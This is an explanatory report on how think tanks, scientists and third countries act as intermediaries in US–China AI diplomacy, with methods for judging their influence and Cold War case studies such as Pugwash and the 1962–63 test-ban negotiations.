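# Non-governmental organisations and third countries as intermediaries in great-power AI diplomacy: what the track record shows

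## What is an intermediary, and what can it do that governments cannot?

After Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan in August 2022, China broke off direct talks between the Chinese and American armed forces. Sarah Beran, at the time the top China official on the US National Security Council, recalled in NPR's *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (2026) that American officials used unofficial meetings of experts to test ideas about the level and topics of renewed talks before negotiating through formal channels. The two presidents restored the military talks in November 2023.

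The experts in those meetings were acting as intermediaries. An intermediary is a person, organisation or state, not itself a party to a dispute, that helps two governments communicate or agree. Think tanks, universities, groups of scientists, private mediators and third countries have all done this between rival powers, on subjects including nuclear disarmament, climate change and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Think tanks and universities fit the definition a little loosely. *From Geneva* (Hass and Edelman, 2026) describes a dialogue on AI and national security that the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University in Beijing have led for seven years. Neither is neutral, since Brookings is American and Tsinghua is a Chinese state university, but they count as intermediaries because neither can commit its government to anything.

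### Tracks, back channels and third countries

Diplomats classify talks by who takes part. Track 1 talks are official talks between governments, whose delegates speak on instructions. Track 2 talks are unofficial talks between experts and former officials, and their results bind no government. Track 1.5 talks include both serving officials and private experts. The officials usually attend in a personal capacity so that they can discuss ideas without stating their government's position. The distinction between official and unofficial talks is less clear in practice, because a professor at a Track 2 meeting may have spoken at length with the foreign ministry the week before and may report to it the week after.

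The term "Track Two" goes back to Joseph Montville, an American foreign service officer. According to *Track Two Diplomacy in Theory and Practice*, he used it in 1981 for "unofficial, informal interaction between members of adversarial groups or nations", and wanted fellow diplomats to take such meetings more seriously. His definition included attempts to influence public opinion as well as attempts to help negotiators. *Track I.5 & Track II Diplomacy*, from the National Committee on American Foreign Policy, a New York group that runs such dialogues, cites a narrower definition by William Perry, a former US Secretary of Defense, who described Track 2 as dialogue between non-officials that fills the gap in the official dialogue. Unofficial talks on AI between Americans and Chinese mostly fit Perry's definition better than Montville's, since their audience is a small number of people in the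 two governments.

A back channel is a secret line of communication between governments that bypasses their normal diplomats. Its participants speak for their leaders, even if almost nobody else in the government knows of it, whereas participants in a Track 2 meeting speak for themselves. People confuse the two because governments sometimes use a Track 2 meeting as a back channel, by giving a participant a message to deliver.

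Third countries act as intermediaries in two ways. A host country provides the place, the invitation and often the agenda for talks between others. A go-between state, which this report also calls a "proxy state", carries messages or puts forward proposals for a great power. The term is unrelated to proxy war, in which a great power fights its rival through someone else's army.

### The jobs an intermediary can do

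The United States and China keep embassies in each other's capitals, and their presidents can telephone each other. They still need intermediaries, largely because whatever an official says counts as the government's word. It goes on the record, invites a reply and gives opponents at home something to attack. The other reasons are more mundane and have to do with time and expertise.

Providing a place and an invitation is the simplest of these jobs. A government that asks its rival for a meeting reveals that it wants one, and may have to pay for it with a concession or endure a public refusal. Travelling to the rival's capital can look like paying court. When a university or a third country issues the invitation, each side merely accepts. The National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit, has worked in this way since 1972, when it sponsored a visit by table-tennis players. (Beran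 was about to become its president when she spoke to NPR, so her account of what unofficial meetings can do comes from someone with a stake in them.)

Intermediaries are most useful for carrying messages when two governments have no diplomatic relations or have stopped answering each other. Even when governments are talking, the recipient of an official message has to accept it, reject it or visibly ignore it. A trusted third party can deliver the same words in conversation, explain what the sender meant and report how the other side reacted. Washington and Beijing have less need of this. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua talks, concedes in the conversation with Ryan Hass that Track 2 can never claim more access than Track 1. Unofficial talks between the two countries more often convey background. Scott Kennedy of the Center for Strategic and International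 Studies, another Washington think tank, told NPR that they make policy circles on each side more aware of the other's red lines and how it reaches decisions.

Trying out ideas, the job Beran described, depends on deniability, which is a government's ability to disown an idea raised in an unofficial channel. If Washington officially proposes a quarterly meeting of senior commanders, Beijing can treat the proposal as an opening bid and ask for something in return, or refuse and publicise the refusal. Members of Congress can denounce the plan before anyone has discussed it. If a retired general suggests the same meeting at unofficial talks in Beijing and the Chinese side dislikes it, Washington learns of the objection without running these risks. Edelman calls this "total deniability" and counts it among the main values of Track 2.

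Because that protection lets a government disown the speaker, the listener cannot be sure that the government supports the idea. An official eventually has to propose it formally. Officials did so for the military talks, and the two armed forces held meetings in December 2023 and January 2024, as the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, reported in *China, U.S. Restore Military Communications*.

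Intermediaries can also build a shared vocabulary and a common technical understanding, and on AI this may be where governments are weakest. According to NPR, American officials tend to worry about cyber vulnerabilities and losing control of AI systems, while Chinese officials worry about the stability of their regime and making their own hardware. Two delegations could therefore agree to "reduce AI risk" and go home with incompatible ideas of what they had promised. Finding that out beforehand takes long, detailed discussion, and Edelman remembers from government service that officials have no time for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies". They often lack the knowledge too. Edelman notes that AI came out of private companies with much help from universities, so states do not have the monopoly on it that they have on nuclear weapons.

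The incident channel shows how much such groundwork can matter. Washington and Beijing agreed in September 2026 to set up this direct line for warning of serious AI incidents, but Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which kinds of incident would warrant using it and what each side would have to tell the other. Engineers and lawyers from the two countries can work on questions like these for months without either government having to take a position.

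Once experts share terms, they can readily move on to drafting text. A ministry usually has to clear the wording of a proposal with several others, and clear it again after each change, and the rival government checks every line for a trap. A draft that experts from both countries write together belongs to neither government. Edelman likens the process to a United Nations group of governmental experts on cybersecurity in which he took part. Its members tried to anticipate where policy was going and wrote down common understandings, and governments could take up some of them or none. (Governments nominate the members of such a group, so it is closer to an official process than a Track 2 meeting is.) The Oslo Accords of 1993 between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization are the best-known example of unofficial talks that ended in an agreement. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington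 non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, recounts in *Risky Business* that the accords grew out of Track 2 discussions before the talks became official.

Finally, an intermediary can maintain contact when officials stop talking. Governments break off talks to show anger, and returning early looks like backing down. When China suspended military talks in protest at Pelosi's visit, for example, it could not resume them quickly without weakening the protest. Private experts are free to keep meeting. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), which Congress founded to work on ending conflicts, lists maintaining contact among the purposes of unofficial diplomacy, along with holding conversations that officials "sometimes cannot or will not" hold. Much of this contact seems to achieve nothing at the time. Hass says progress in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue has been uneven,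 with rounds of meetings that seemed to go nowhere and then sudden jumps in how productive they were. Kennedy says Track 2 talks can "buy time" and prepare the ground for new engagement, but they need some support from both governments and cannot make up for an absence of leadership.

No single meeting does all of these jobs well, because some of them conflict. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology at Johns Hopkins University and the think tank New America, told NPR that people in Track 2 talks speak more candidly partly because they need not reach a consensus that would become public. A group that plans to publish a joint text gives up some of that candour. Inviting serving officials brings an idea closer to the people who could adopt it, but also makes it harder to disown. *Track 2 Dialogues*, an evidence review by Fisher, Tadevosyan and Cuhadar (2023) for the United States Institute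 of Peace, draws on earlier research to build a "contingency model", a guide to which form of dialogue might be useful under which circumstances.

### Hosting, facilitating and mediating

Hosting, facilitation and mediation differ in how far the intermediary gets involved in the substance of the talks. People often say that a country or an organisation "mediated" when it only provided a venue.

If the United States and China were discussing which AI incidents to warn each other about, a host would issue the invitations, find the rooms and perhaps put the question on the agenda. A facilitator would chair the meeting, ask each delegation to list the incidents it would want to hear about, and point out where the lists overlapped, but leave the answer to the delegations. A mediator would propose its own list, with thresholds and deadlines, and try to get both sides to accept it.

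Mediation requires the most trust, because whoever proposes the terms helps decide who gains from them. A great power may be happy for a small country to host talks but not want it to propose terms. A state that presents a great power's proposal is not mediating, even if it does so under its own name, because the terms come from one of the parties. An intermediary can change roles during the same talks. For example, both sides may ask a host for its opinion once it has earned their confidence.

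### The two great powers of AI diplomacy

The great powers in AI diplomacy are the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called them "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world" after talks with Chinese officials in New York (Sedensky, 2026, *Bessent*). At a United Nations conference in Geneva in the summer of 2026, Edelman found that countries with fewer resources felt they had no part in making the AI rules they were given, and wanted more of a say. But Edelman expected talks between Washington and Beijing to stay at the forefront of the global discussion, because they have the most to gain and lose.

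The United States and China also have the most use for intermediaries. Close allies can discuss AI directly whenever they like, but these two accuse each other of stealing technology and of trying to hold the other back, and for long stretches they have had little official conversation about AI. The Biden administration held one dedicated meeting on AI with China, in May 2024. The next took place in September 2026. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) noted, while the two governments were planning it, that it would be the first under President Trump. In the more than two years between those meetings, anyone who wanted a sustained discussion of AI risk between the two countries had to use unofficial channels. This is why most of the record of intermediaries in AI diplomacy concerns the United States and China, with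 other states involved mainly as hosts or go-betweens.

The main official contacts on AI between the two governments, up to early December 2026, were these:

- 15 November 2023, Woodside, California: Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need for government talks on the risks of advanced AI, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023).
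- 14 May 2024, Geneva: delegations from both governments discussed AI risk and safety, according to Watson (2024), in *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks*.
- 16 November 2024, Lima: Biden and Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024).
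- 13–15 May 2026, Beijing: during a state visit whose dates Fudan University (2026) gives, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.
- 19–20 September 2026, New York: Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held talks that included the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).
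- 23–25 September 2026, Washington: Trump and Xi agreed on an AI dialogue, with its next round due in November, and on the incident channel, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).
- 19 November 2026, Shenzhen: Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026); Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

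## How can anyone tell whether an intermediary made a difference?

The Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue was about four years old when Biden and Xi agreed, in November 2023, that their governments should talk about the risks of AI. The timing doesn't show whether the dialogue helped bring about that decision and the official meetings that followed, as participants could argue, or whether two governments worried about the same technology would have talked anyway, as a sceptic could reply.

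The disagreement is about counterfactual influence, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the intermediary. Nobody can observe what would have happened, so any estimate of this influence is an inference, usually from poor evidence.

### Causing an agreement, hastening it and changing its wording

An intermediary may make a difference by causing an agreement that would not otherwise have happened, by bringing forward one that was coming anyway, or by changing an agreement's terms. Each of these claims needs different evidence.

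American and Chinese military talks resumed after November 2023, and the effect of the unofficial meetings Beran described depends on what would have happened without those meetings. If the two armed forces would still not be talking today, the meetings caused the resumption. If the talks would have resumed in the summer of 2024, the meetings brought them forward by some months. If they would have resumed on the same day but with officers of a different rank and a different agenda, the meetings changed their content. Beran's account best supports an effect on content, since the ideas that officials tested concerned the level and topics of the talks.

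The hardest claim to support is that an intermediary caused an agreement, because it requires ruling out every other route to that agreement. The case is stronger for the Oslo Accords than for most. *Oslo and Its Aftermath* (Çuhadar and Dayton, 2012) describes their Track 2 stage as Norwegian-sponsored meetings between Israeli academics and affiliates of the Palestine Liberation Organization (PLO). Those meetings became the negotiation itself, so there is no need to show that ideas passed from one to the other. Whether Israel and the PLO would have reached the same deal another way is still a matter of judgement.

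Even bringing an agreement forward can matter, because a warning line that opens a year early could prevent a disaster in that year. Changes of wording are the easiest to demonstrate because researchers can compare texts.

### Why the evidence is poor

Secrecy causes much of the difficulty. Paffenholz and Hashem (2022), in *Transfer from Track Two Peacebuilding to Track One Peacemaking*, interviewed 31 people who had organised, funded or joined official and unofficial talks on the wars in Yemen and Syria. Several doubted that anyone could track the influence of the unofficial talks. One said that an idea goes through so many versions that nobody can say at the end where it came from. Another said, "we are not sitting in the discussions with all the parties". The interviewees gave examples of success, but mostly in little detail.

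One interviewee's organisation could count how often the United Nations envoy referred to its work when briefing the Security Council, but this is a weak indicator of influence. The envoy for Syria mentioned his Women's Advisory Board, a group of Syrian women, in every statement he made to the Council in 2021. Yet none of the detailed examples of influence that Paffenholz and Hashem collected came from an initiative that women led or took part in.

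Participants have reasons to claim credit, since the organisations that run dialogues need donors and donors like results. Officials, though, have reasons to deny that an intermediary influenced them. A minister who admits that a clause came from a think tank invites questions about who makes policy, and an unofficial channel stays deniable only if officials keep denying it. Officials would therefore probably stay silent about such a channel whether or not it mattered.

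Participants can also be sincerely wrong about what a dialogue changed. *Rethinking the role of track two diplomacy in conflict resolution* examined a programme that brought Turkish and Kurdish participants together to learn from other peace processes. The study found that on the most controversial issues they partly fitted the lessons to what they already believed. Participants may therefore credit a dialogue with ideas they already held, which is a problem for a field that relies heavily on interviews with them. De Vries and Maoz, in *Tracking for peace*, say that researchers have rarely examined the effects of Israeli–Palestinian Track 2 meetings, and their own study draws on the experiences of Israeli-Jewish participants.

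### Selection effects

Even with perfect records, comparing disputes that had an intermediary with disputes that did not would distort estimates of the intermediary's effect, because the two groups differ before the intermediary does anything. Researchers call this distortion a selection effect.

Governments tend to permit a channel when they already want a deal. Without strong outside pressure, the parties to an intractable conflict negotiate only if they want to end it and think talks might succeed, according to *Prenegotiation Development of Optimism in Intractable Conflict* (2015). Wanting a deal can therefore lead governments to permit a channel and later to reach an agreement, even if the channel contributes nothing.

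Çuhadar and Dayton's inventory of 79 unofficial Israeli–Palestinian initiatives between 1992 and 2004 fits this pattern. They counted 28 initiatives aimed purely at a political outcome during the official negotiations after Oslo, and only 9 after those negotiations collapsed and the second Intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in 2000. Initiatives aimed purely at building relationships numbered 14 in each period. Experts were busiest drafting solutions while officials were already negotiating, so a simple count would link the drafting to diplomatic progress whether or not it helped.

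The bias can also run the other way. *Bias and balance in civil war mediation* points out that mediators tend to get the most difficult cases, which the parties could not settle by themselves. Suppose 80% of easy disputes and 20% of hard ones settle without help, and mediators take only the hard ones and raise their settlement rate to 40%. Mediation has doubled the chance of settlement, but anyone who compares mediated disputes (40%) with unmediated ones (80%) will conclude that it halves the chance.

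A study of two centuries of wars, which includes the chapter *Talking to Fight*, found that outside pressure for peace made negotiations more frequent whether or not the warring parties wanted to stop fighting. A meeting is therefore poor evidence that the parties want a deal, let alone that an intermediary has influenced them.

People seldom write about failed channels because the organisers have little to advertise, the governments have nothing to announce, and scholars prefer cases in which something happened. The success rate among published cases is therefore much higher than the real one.

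### Following an idea from meeting to text

Process tracing is a way of testing a causal claim within a single case. The researcher breaks the claim into steps, asks what evidence each step would have left if it had happened, and asks whether a rival explanation would have left the same evidence.

In a simple invented case, American and Chinese experts agree on a sentence in March, one of them sends it to a ministry in a memo in April, an official puts it into a draft in June, and the two governments publish it in November. A researcher would want to see the memo, find out who received it and compare the ministry's drafts from before and after it arrived. If the sentence was already in a February draft, the experts' agreement can't have been its source. If the same words appear in an earlier UN resolution, the official could have copied them from there. An unusual phrase found only in the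 experts' text and the later drafts would be strong evidence that the experts influenced the wording. The joint statement on nuclear weapons that Biden and Xi made in Lima in 2024 is a good candidate for this test.

Political scientists call a test that can disprove a claim but does little to confirm it a hoop test. If the expert never had any contact with the ministry, the memo story is false, but contact proves little because experts meet officials all the time. Passing a smoking-gun test, by contrast, is strong evidence that a claim is true. A copy of the memo with "use this wording" in the official's handwriting would nearly prove the story, though its absence would mean little because such papers rarely become public.

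A claim that depends on a long chain of steps is less likely to be true than it looks. If there are four steps and each is 80% likely given the ones before it, the whole claim is only about 41% likely (0.8⁴).

The Northern Ireland peace process had a chain of this kind. Pruitt (2008) describes how messages passed between Gerry Adams, the leader of the republican party Sinn Féin, and British officials through John Hume, a moderate nationalist politician, and Irish officials. A long series of these exchanges led to the talks that produced the Good Friday Agreement of 1998. A historian can test each link separately, for example by asking what Hume told Irish officials and whether they passed it on. But Pruitt also mentions at least two other back channels between Sinn Féin and the British government, so even if the evidence confirms every link in Hume's chain, the messages might have reached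 the British by another route without him. Process tracing is better at establishing that an idea took a certain path than at showing that no other path was open.

### Research on transfer

Scholars of unofficial diplomacy use "transfer" to mean the movement of ideas, texts or contacts into official policy. Paffenholz and Hashem quote a definition by Ronald Fisher, one of the field's founders, that covers both changes in people, such as new attitudes, and products, such as a framework for negotiation. *Transfer 2.0* (2020), by Çuhadar and Paffenholz, extends the concept to national dialogue conferences, consultations and other ways of widening peace talks. Fisher's narrower definition suits American–Chinese talks on AI better, because the audience for those talks is mostly officials.

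Fisher was mainly interested in prenegotiation, the stage at which adversaries work out whether to negotiate and about what. *Paving the Way* (Fisher, 2005) collects case studies from the conflict between Malaysia and Indonesia in the 1960s to the Peru–Ecuador peace process of the late 1990s, and argues that unofficial work can make a significant and sometimes essential contribution. *Assessing the Contingency Model of Third-Party Intervention in Successful Cases of Prenegotiation* (Fisher, 2007) compares five cases and identifies how the results of unofficial meetings reached officials. The comparison gave some support to his idea that unofficial workshops and official mediation complement each other at different stages of a conflict, but the order of events varied too much for the model to apply strictly.

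As the second title indicates, Fisher chose cases that had succeeded. Studying successes is a reasonable way to learn how transfer works when it does, but it cannot show how often transfer fails or whether the failures had the same features. If every channel included a former minister, whether it succeeded or failed, the presence of former ministers would not explain why some channels succeeded.

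*Assessing transfer from track two diplomacy* (Çuhadar, 2009) avoided part of this problem by comparing four Israeli–Palestinian initiatives, on water or Jerusalem, without selecting only those that had worked. Organisers in both fields relied mainly on recruiting influential people. The initiatives were more successful at influencing the negotiating process, chiefly through what negotiators learned, than at influencing the outcome. In the one case Çuhadar found where an unofficial initiative did shape an outcome, the organisers had carried out their transfer strategy well, the negotiators were open to outside information and there was political will.

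One success cannot show which of those conditions mattered. Two of them also describe governments that were ready to change their positions, so the selection problem applies here too, because transfer worked where agreement was already more likely. Çuhadar also identified a barrier, in that people and ideas passed unevenly from the unofficial talks into the official ones.

An intermediary can also transfer its ideas to official negotiators without influencing the outcome. Çuhadar and Dayton report that an Israeli organisation which had run a dialogue on Jerusalem passed its ideas to the American mediators before and during the Camp David summit of 2000, and that the mediators tried some of them at the table. That is as much as any Track 2 organiser could hope for, but the summit ended without an agreement. Most practitioners interviewed for the same article had only vague notions of how their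 influential participants would bring about change, and Çuhadar and Dayton describe the field's beliefs about what helps transfer as "yet to be validated".

### What the statistics can add

*The effectiveness of tracks of diplomacy strategies in third-party interventions* (Böhmelt, 2010) was the first statistical study of official and unofficial mediation across many conflicts. It probably used the International Conflict Management records, since Böhmelt's book *International Mediation Interaction* has one chapter on those records and another on the same question.

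He used a Heckman selection model, which deals with the problem of the hard disputes by estimating two equations together:

- Mediation occurs if aW + u is greater than zero.
- Success = bX + e, observed only where mediation occurred.

W stands for the known factors that bring in a mediator, and X for those that affect success, including whether the mediator is official. The terms u and e stand for unmeasured factors. If some unmeasured stubbornness both attracts mediators and prevents settlement, u and e will be correlated, and an ordinary comparison will make mediators look less effective than they are. The model estimates the correlation and corrects for it. The correction is most reliable when W includes something that affects whether mediators come but not whether they succeed, and such factors are hard to find.

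Böhmelt found that official (Track 1) efforts tended to be the most effective, which he attributed to their greater leverage and resources. Combining official and unofficial efforts could work better than either alone.

These are averages over many conflicts, so they cannot show whether a particular channel mattered. An unofficial dialogue that helped prepare for official mediation might also be recorded in such data as an official success. The leverage explanation may not apply to AI diplomacy, because no third party has much leverage over Washington or Beijing.

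Later quantitative work has improved the comparisons but has mostly addressed other questions. Ari (2022) built a dataset of negotiations in civil conflicts from 1975 to 2013, the first to put mediated and direct talks in a single framework. Researchers can use it to compare talks that had a mediator with talks that had none, which is fairer than comparing mediated conflicts with all others. *Summit Meetings* (2021), which is closer to great-power rivalry, covers meetings between American and Soviet or Russian leaders from 1943 to 2014. It finds that conflicts prompted the summits but that the summits did not help to manage them. Meetings between professors should have smaller effects that are harder to see, so statistical studies are unlikely to find a benefit from those either. The 2023 review by Fisher and colleagues covers unofficial dialogues directly, but it has the same gaps as the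 earlier research it synthesises.

### How much should a piece of evidence count?

A small calculation with illustrative numbers shows why some evidence deserves much more weight than the rest. It starts with even odds that a channel mattered, meaning it changed at least the wording of an agreement. For each piece of evidence, we then estimate how likely it would be if the channel mattered and how likely if it did not. Bayes' rule multiplies the starting odds by the ratio of the first likelihood to the second.

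A participant's claim of credit is weak evidence that the channel mattered. Suppose we start at 50%, and such a claim is 90% likely if the channel mattered and 70% likely if it did not. The claim then raises the probability to only about 56%. A document that shows an official copying the channel's text is much rarer but stronger evidence. If the chance of finding one is, say, 30% when the channel mattered and 3% when it did not, finding it raises the probability from 50% to about 91%.

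| Evidence | Likelihood if the channel mattered | Likelihood if it did not | Result from a 50% start | Result from a 25% start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A participant claims credit | 90% | 70% | 56% | 30% |
| A document shows an official copying the text | 30% | 3% | 91% | 77% |
| A search finds no such document | 70% | 97% | 42% | 19% |

A 50% starting probability that a channel made a difference is probably too high for most channels, given how rarely Çuhadar found an effect on outcomes. The last column shows how much the result depends on that starting probability. Searching for evidence of influence and finding none lowers the probability only modestly. It should lower it even less for recent American–Chinese talks, because most of the relevant government files are closed and researchers would find nothing whether or not the channel made a difference.

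Three independent claims of credit would raise the probability that an intermediary made a difference from 50% to only about 68%. Claims from people who sat in the same room and have discussed it since would raise it less, because they are not independent.

### Four grades of evidence

The following chapters use a four-step scale to grade claims of influence. The scale was created for this report and is not established in the research literature.

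- **A, traced in documents.** Drafts, memos, minutes or similar records show an idea or text passing from the intermediary into official policy.
- **B, confirmed by an official who received the idea.** Someone on the government side says that it came from the intermediary and that the government used it.
- **C, asserted only by participants.** The people who ran or attended the channel say that it had an effect, and nobody on the receiving side has confirmed it.
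- **D, activity with no traced effect.** The meetings took place and perhaps produced a text, but nothing connects them to an official decision.

The grades measure the strength of the evidence, not the importance of the effect. A channel graded D may have mattered a great deal in ways that will stay secret for decades. Each grade also applies only to a particular claim, so an A for the claim that an intermediary shaped a clause's wording would not show that the agreement depended on the intermediary. The Camp David story, as Çuhadar and Dayton tell it, gets a C because it rests on practitioners' accounts. Confirmation from one of the American mediators would raise it to a B.

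## What did scientists and private groups achieve between the superpowers in the Cold War?

Historians can now check some claims about unofficial Cold War diplomacy against what leaders wrote at the time, because governments have opened enough of their files. Many of these claims concern the Pugwash conferences, which began in July 1957 when 22 scientists from both sides met at the industrialist Cyrus Eaton's home in Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Three of the four cases below grew out of these conferences, and the fourth began with an American environmental group.

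### Sealed boxes and the test ban

In 1962 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on nuclear tests. They could detect each other's explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water from a distance, but a small underground explosion could look like an earthquake on a seismograph. The Western governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of suspicious tremors, which Moscow regarded as spying. Jacobson and Stein (1966) based *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* on the negotiating records and interviews with many of the American participants. They recount that the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year in July 1960 and withdrew the offer in November 1961. Washington wanted roughly one inspection for every five unidentified tremors, which would mean 12 inspections in a year with 60 such tremors.

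Pugwash held two conferences in England in the late summer of 1962. *Pugwash 1962* (Dyson, 1962) describes the first, at Cambridge in August, as small, informal and devoted to disarmament. About 200 people attended the second, in London in early September, where three American and three Soviet scientists signed and published a proposal for sealed seismic stations, soon called "black boxes", that would record tremors automatically with no resident crew. With enough of these stations, the six wrote, an international commission would "need to request very few on-site inspections". This would spare Moscow most of the inspectors it objected to, though the Soviet signatories had implicitly conceded that there would be some.

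The Soviet leader took up the proposal within three weeks. On 28 September, in *Khrushchev to Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) asked Kennedy whether he had noticed a suggestion made at Pugwash by two British scientists, Edward Bullard and William Penney. He wrote that "it appears that the scientists are already in agreement" and offered to accept two or three of the stations in the earthquake zones of each nuclear power, with others near its borders.

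Kennedy discussed the letter the next day with two former ambassadors to Moscow and secretly recorded the conversation, which Naftali, Zelikow and colleagues transcribed in *Meeting on the Soviet Union on 29 September 1962*. Llewellyn Thompson thought the stations would add some assurance, because the Americans would notice if one stopped reporting. Charles Bohlen objected that no reading could distinguish certain natural events from a nuclear explosion. Kennedy welcomed the Pugwash ideas, "particularly those of British scientists Bullard and Penney", in his reply of 8 October, *Message From President Kennedy to Chairman Khrushchev*. But his own scientists wanted far more than two or three stations, and still wanted a modest number of inspections.

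The Soviet delegation proposed the stations at the Geneva disarmament talks on 3 December and named three sites a week later. On 19 December Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy again, repeating the offer of three stations and agreeing to two or three inspections a year.

The claim that an idea from Pugwash entered Soviet policy is rated A on the evidence scale because Khrushchev named the conference as his source. The Cuban missile crisis can't explain his interest in the stations, since he first accepted them about a month before it peaked. The crisis may help explain why he added inspections in December, although that offer was largely a return to the Soviet position of 1960.

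It is less certain that the scientists thought of the stations themselves. By 28 December, Kennedy (1963), in *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*, no longer mentioned Bullard and Penney and described the stations as a Soviet proposal that some American scientists had discussed. Jacobson and Stein also report a Western understanding that Soviet scientists had introduced the idea. If Soviet officials sent it to London with their delegation, they were using Pugwash to test a government idea deniably, and Khrushchev was accepting a suggestion from his own side that had been presented as British.

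### How many inspections would Washington accept?

In his December letter, Khrushchev surprised the Americans by writing that Arthur Dean, the chief US negotiator, had told Deputy Foreign Minister Vasily Kuznetsov that two to four inspections a year would be enough. Dean denied saying this. Moscow could have got the impression from several conversations that autumn, some of them official.

| Conversation in 1962 | What the Americans said, by their own account | What Moscow took from it |
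|---|---|---|
| Scientists at the London Pugwash meeting, September | Some suggested privately that the West would be satisfied with very few inspections | Khrushchev told Kennedy that the scientists' agreement made rapid progress possible |
| Dean and Kuznetsov, New York, 30 October and 7 November | Dean refused two or three and, at the second meeting, spoke of eight to ten | Khrushchev wrote that Dean had called two to four sufficient |
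| Jerome Wiesner and Yevgeny Fedorov, Washington, late October | If Moscow accepted a small number, Washington could reduce its own figure | Khrushchev apparently concluded that three would do |

Wiesner was Kennedy's science adviser, and Fedorov was a Soviet scientist he knew from Pugwash. According to Jacobson and Stein, Wiesner wanted to restart the negotiations and did not mean to suggest that the United States could accept as few as three or four inspections. The United States was still demanding at least 12 at that point. But because Wiesner was a presidential adviser speaking privately, the Soviets had no reliable way to tell whether he was making an offer.

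*Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (Dean, 1963) gives the most detailed account of the New York meetings. Dean wrote it after Kuznetsov claimed in Geneva that Dean had agreed to three stations and three inspections. Dean recalled that he had at first spoken only of being "reasonable". Kuznetsov remembered him saying a "small" number, so at the second meeting Dean explained what "small" meant. He also said that two or three inspections were too few, because the United States would never dare to use its last one and have none left for the rest of the year. By his reasoning, a quota of three would in practice amount to about one.

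Khrushchev later gave his side to Norman Cousins, an American magazine editor who visited him in 1963. He said he had persuaded the Soviet Council of Ministers to offer three inspections, believing this would settle the matter. He felt betrayed when the Americans held to eight to ten in talks that January. He said he could not ask his colleagues for a second concession after assuring them the first would be enough.

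Officials also caused this kind of confusion. Khrushchev's September letter also implied that Washington might accept a long moratorium on underground tests, and proposed five years. Naftali and colleagues trace this to a private meeting between the president's brother, Robert Kennedy, and the Soviet ambassador. On the recording, the president recalls that his brother may have mentioned six months. The secrecy of the correspondence made such errors harder to correct. When Wiesner joined the discussion on 29 September, the president asked him how to answer Soviet criticisms of the American position, but did not tell him that the criticisms came from a letter by Khrushchev.

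The misunderstanding did damage, but it probably did not prevent a complete test ban. In the January talks the Soviets would not discuss how inspections would work, including who would choose the sites and how large an area inspectors could search. The Americans said they might accept seven automatic stations on Soviet soil, but the Soviets refused to allow more than three. Washington was not ready either. On 12 February 1963 Wiesner warned, in *Memorandum from Wiesner to Fisher, February 12*, that the United States had no clear position on many of the remaining issues. Meanwhile, Republicans in Congress were attacking the offers Kennedy had already made.

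The three governments signed a more limited treaty on 5 August 1963. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allowed them underground. British Pugwash (2025), the movement's British branch, claims that the 1962 meeting and the discussions after it influenced the signing. It misdates the signing to October, when the treaty took effect.

That claim gets only a C. The black boxes addressed the problem of underground tests, which the treaty avoided by leaving those tests legal. There are also strong rival explanations for the treaty. The National Security Archive, a Washington research group that collects declassified records, has published 65 American documents on the negotiations that show officials' concern about world opinion, pressure from allies, the Soviet weapons programme and the spread of nuclear weapons. Jacobson and Stein also cite the shock of the missile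 crisis and the fact that both sides were learning less from each new atmospheric test. Pugwash may have kept the discussion of verification alive, but the evidence for its influence on the treaty comes from its own members.

### The Doty group and missile defence

While the London conference discussed seismic stations, some of its members were planning a smaller forum. Brennan's *Personal Notes on the "Pugwash" Conferences on Science & World Affairs* (1963) recounts an evening meeting at Cambridge between five Soviet participants and five Americans, including Paul Doty, a Harvard biochemist, and Henry Kissinger, then a Harvard professor. They discussed forming a full-time group of Soviet and American scholars on arms control. The Soviets were ready to begin and were waiting for the Americans to find enough strong members. The discussions led to a series of private meetings from 1964 onwards,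 usually known as the Doty group.

Brennan's notes also illustrate how arguments spread at such meetings. He explained to several Soviet participants how a government could fit nuclear weapons with combination locks that only a distant headquarters could open. Most of them showed little interest. The physicist Lev Artsimovich, one of the six who signed the black-box proposal, studied Brennan's sketch, pointed out that the headquarters would become an attractive target, and put the sketch in his pocket. What happened to it afterwards is unknown, so the episode gets a D.

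The Doty group and Pugwash both spent much of the 1960s on anti-ballistic missile (ABM) systems, which try to shoot down incoming warheads. The American scientists argued against these systems, which surprised many people because defence sounds harmless. If one country builds interceptors that can stop 100 warheads, its rival can restore the old threat by adding 100 warheads, often more cheaply, and both countries end up with more weapons and no more safety. ABM systems could also make a crisis more dangerous. A system that would fail against a full attack might still stop the few missiles a rival had left after being struck first, which would make striking first more tempting.

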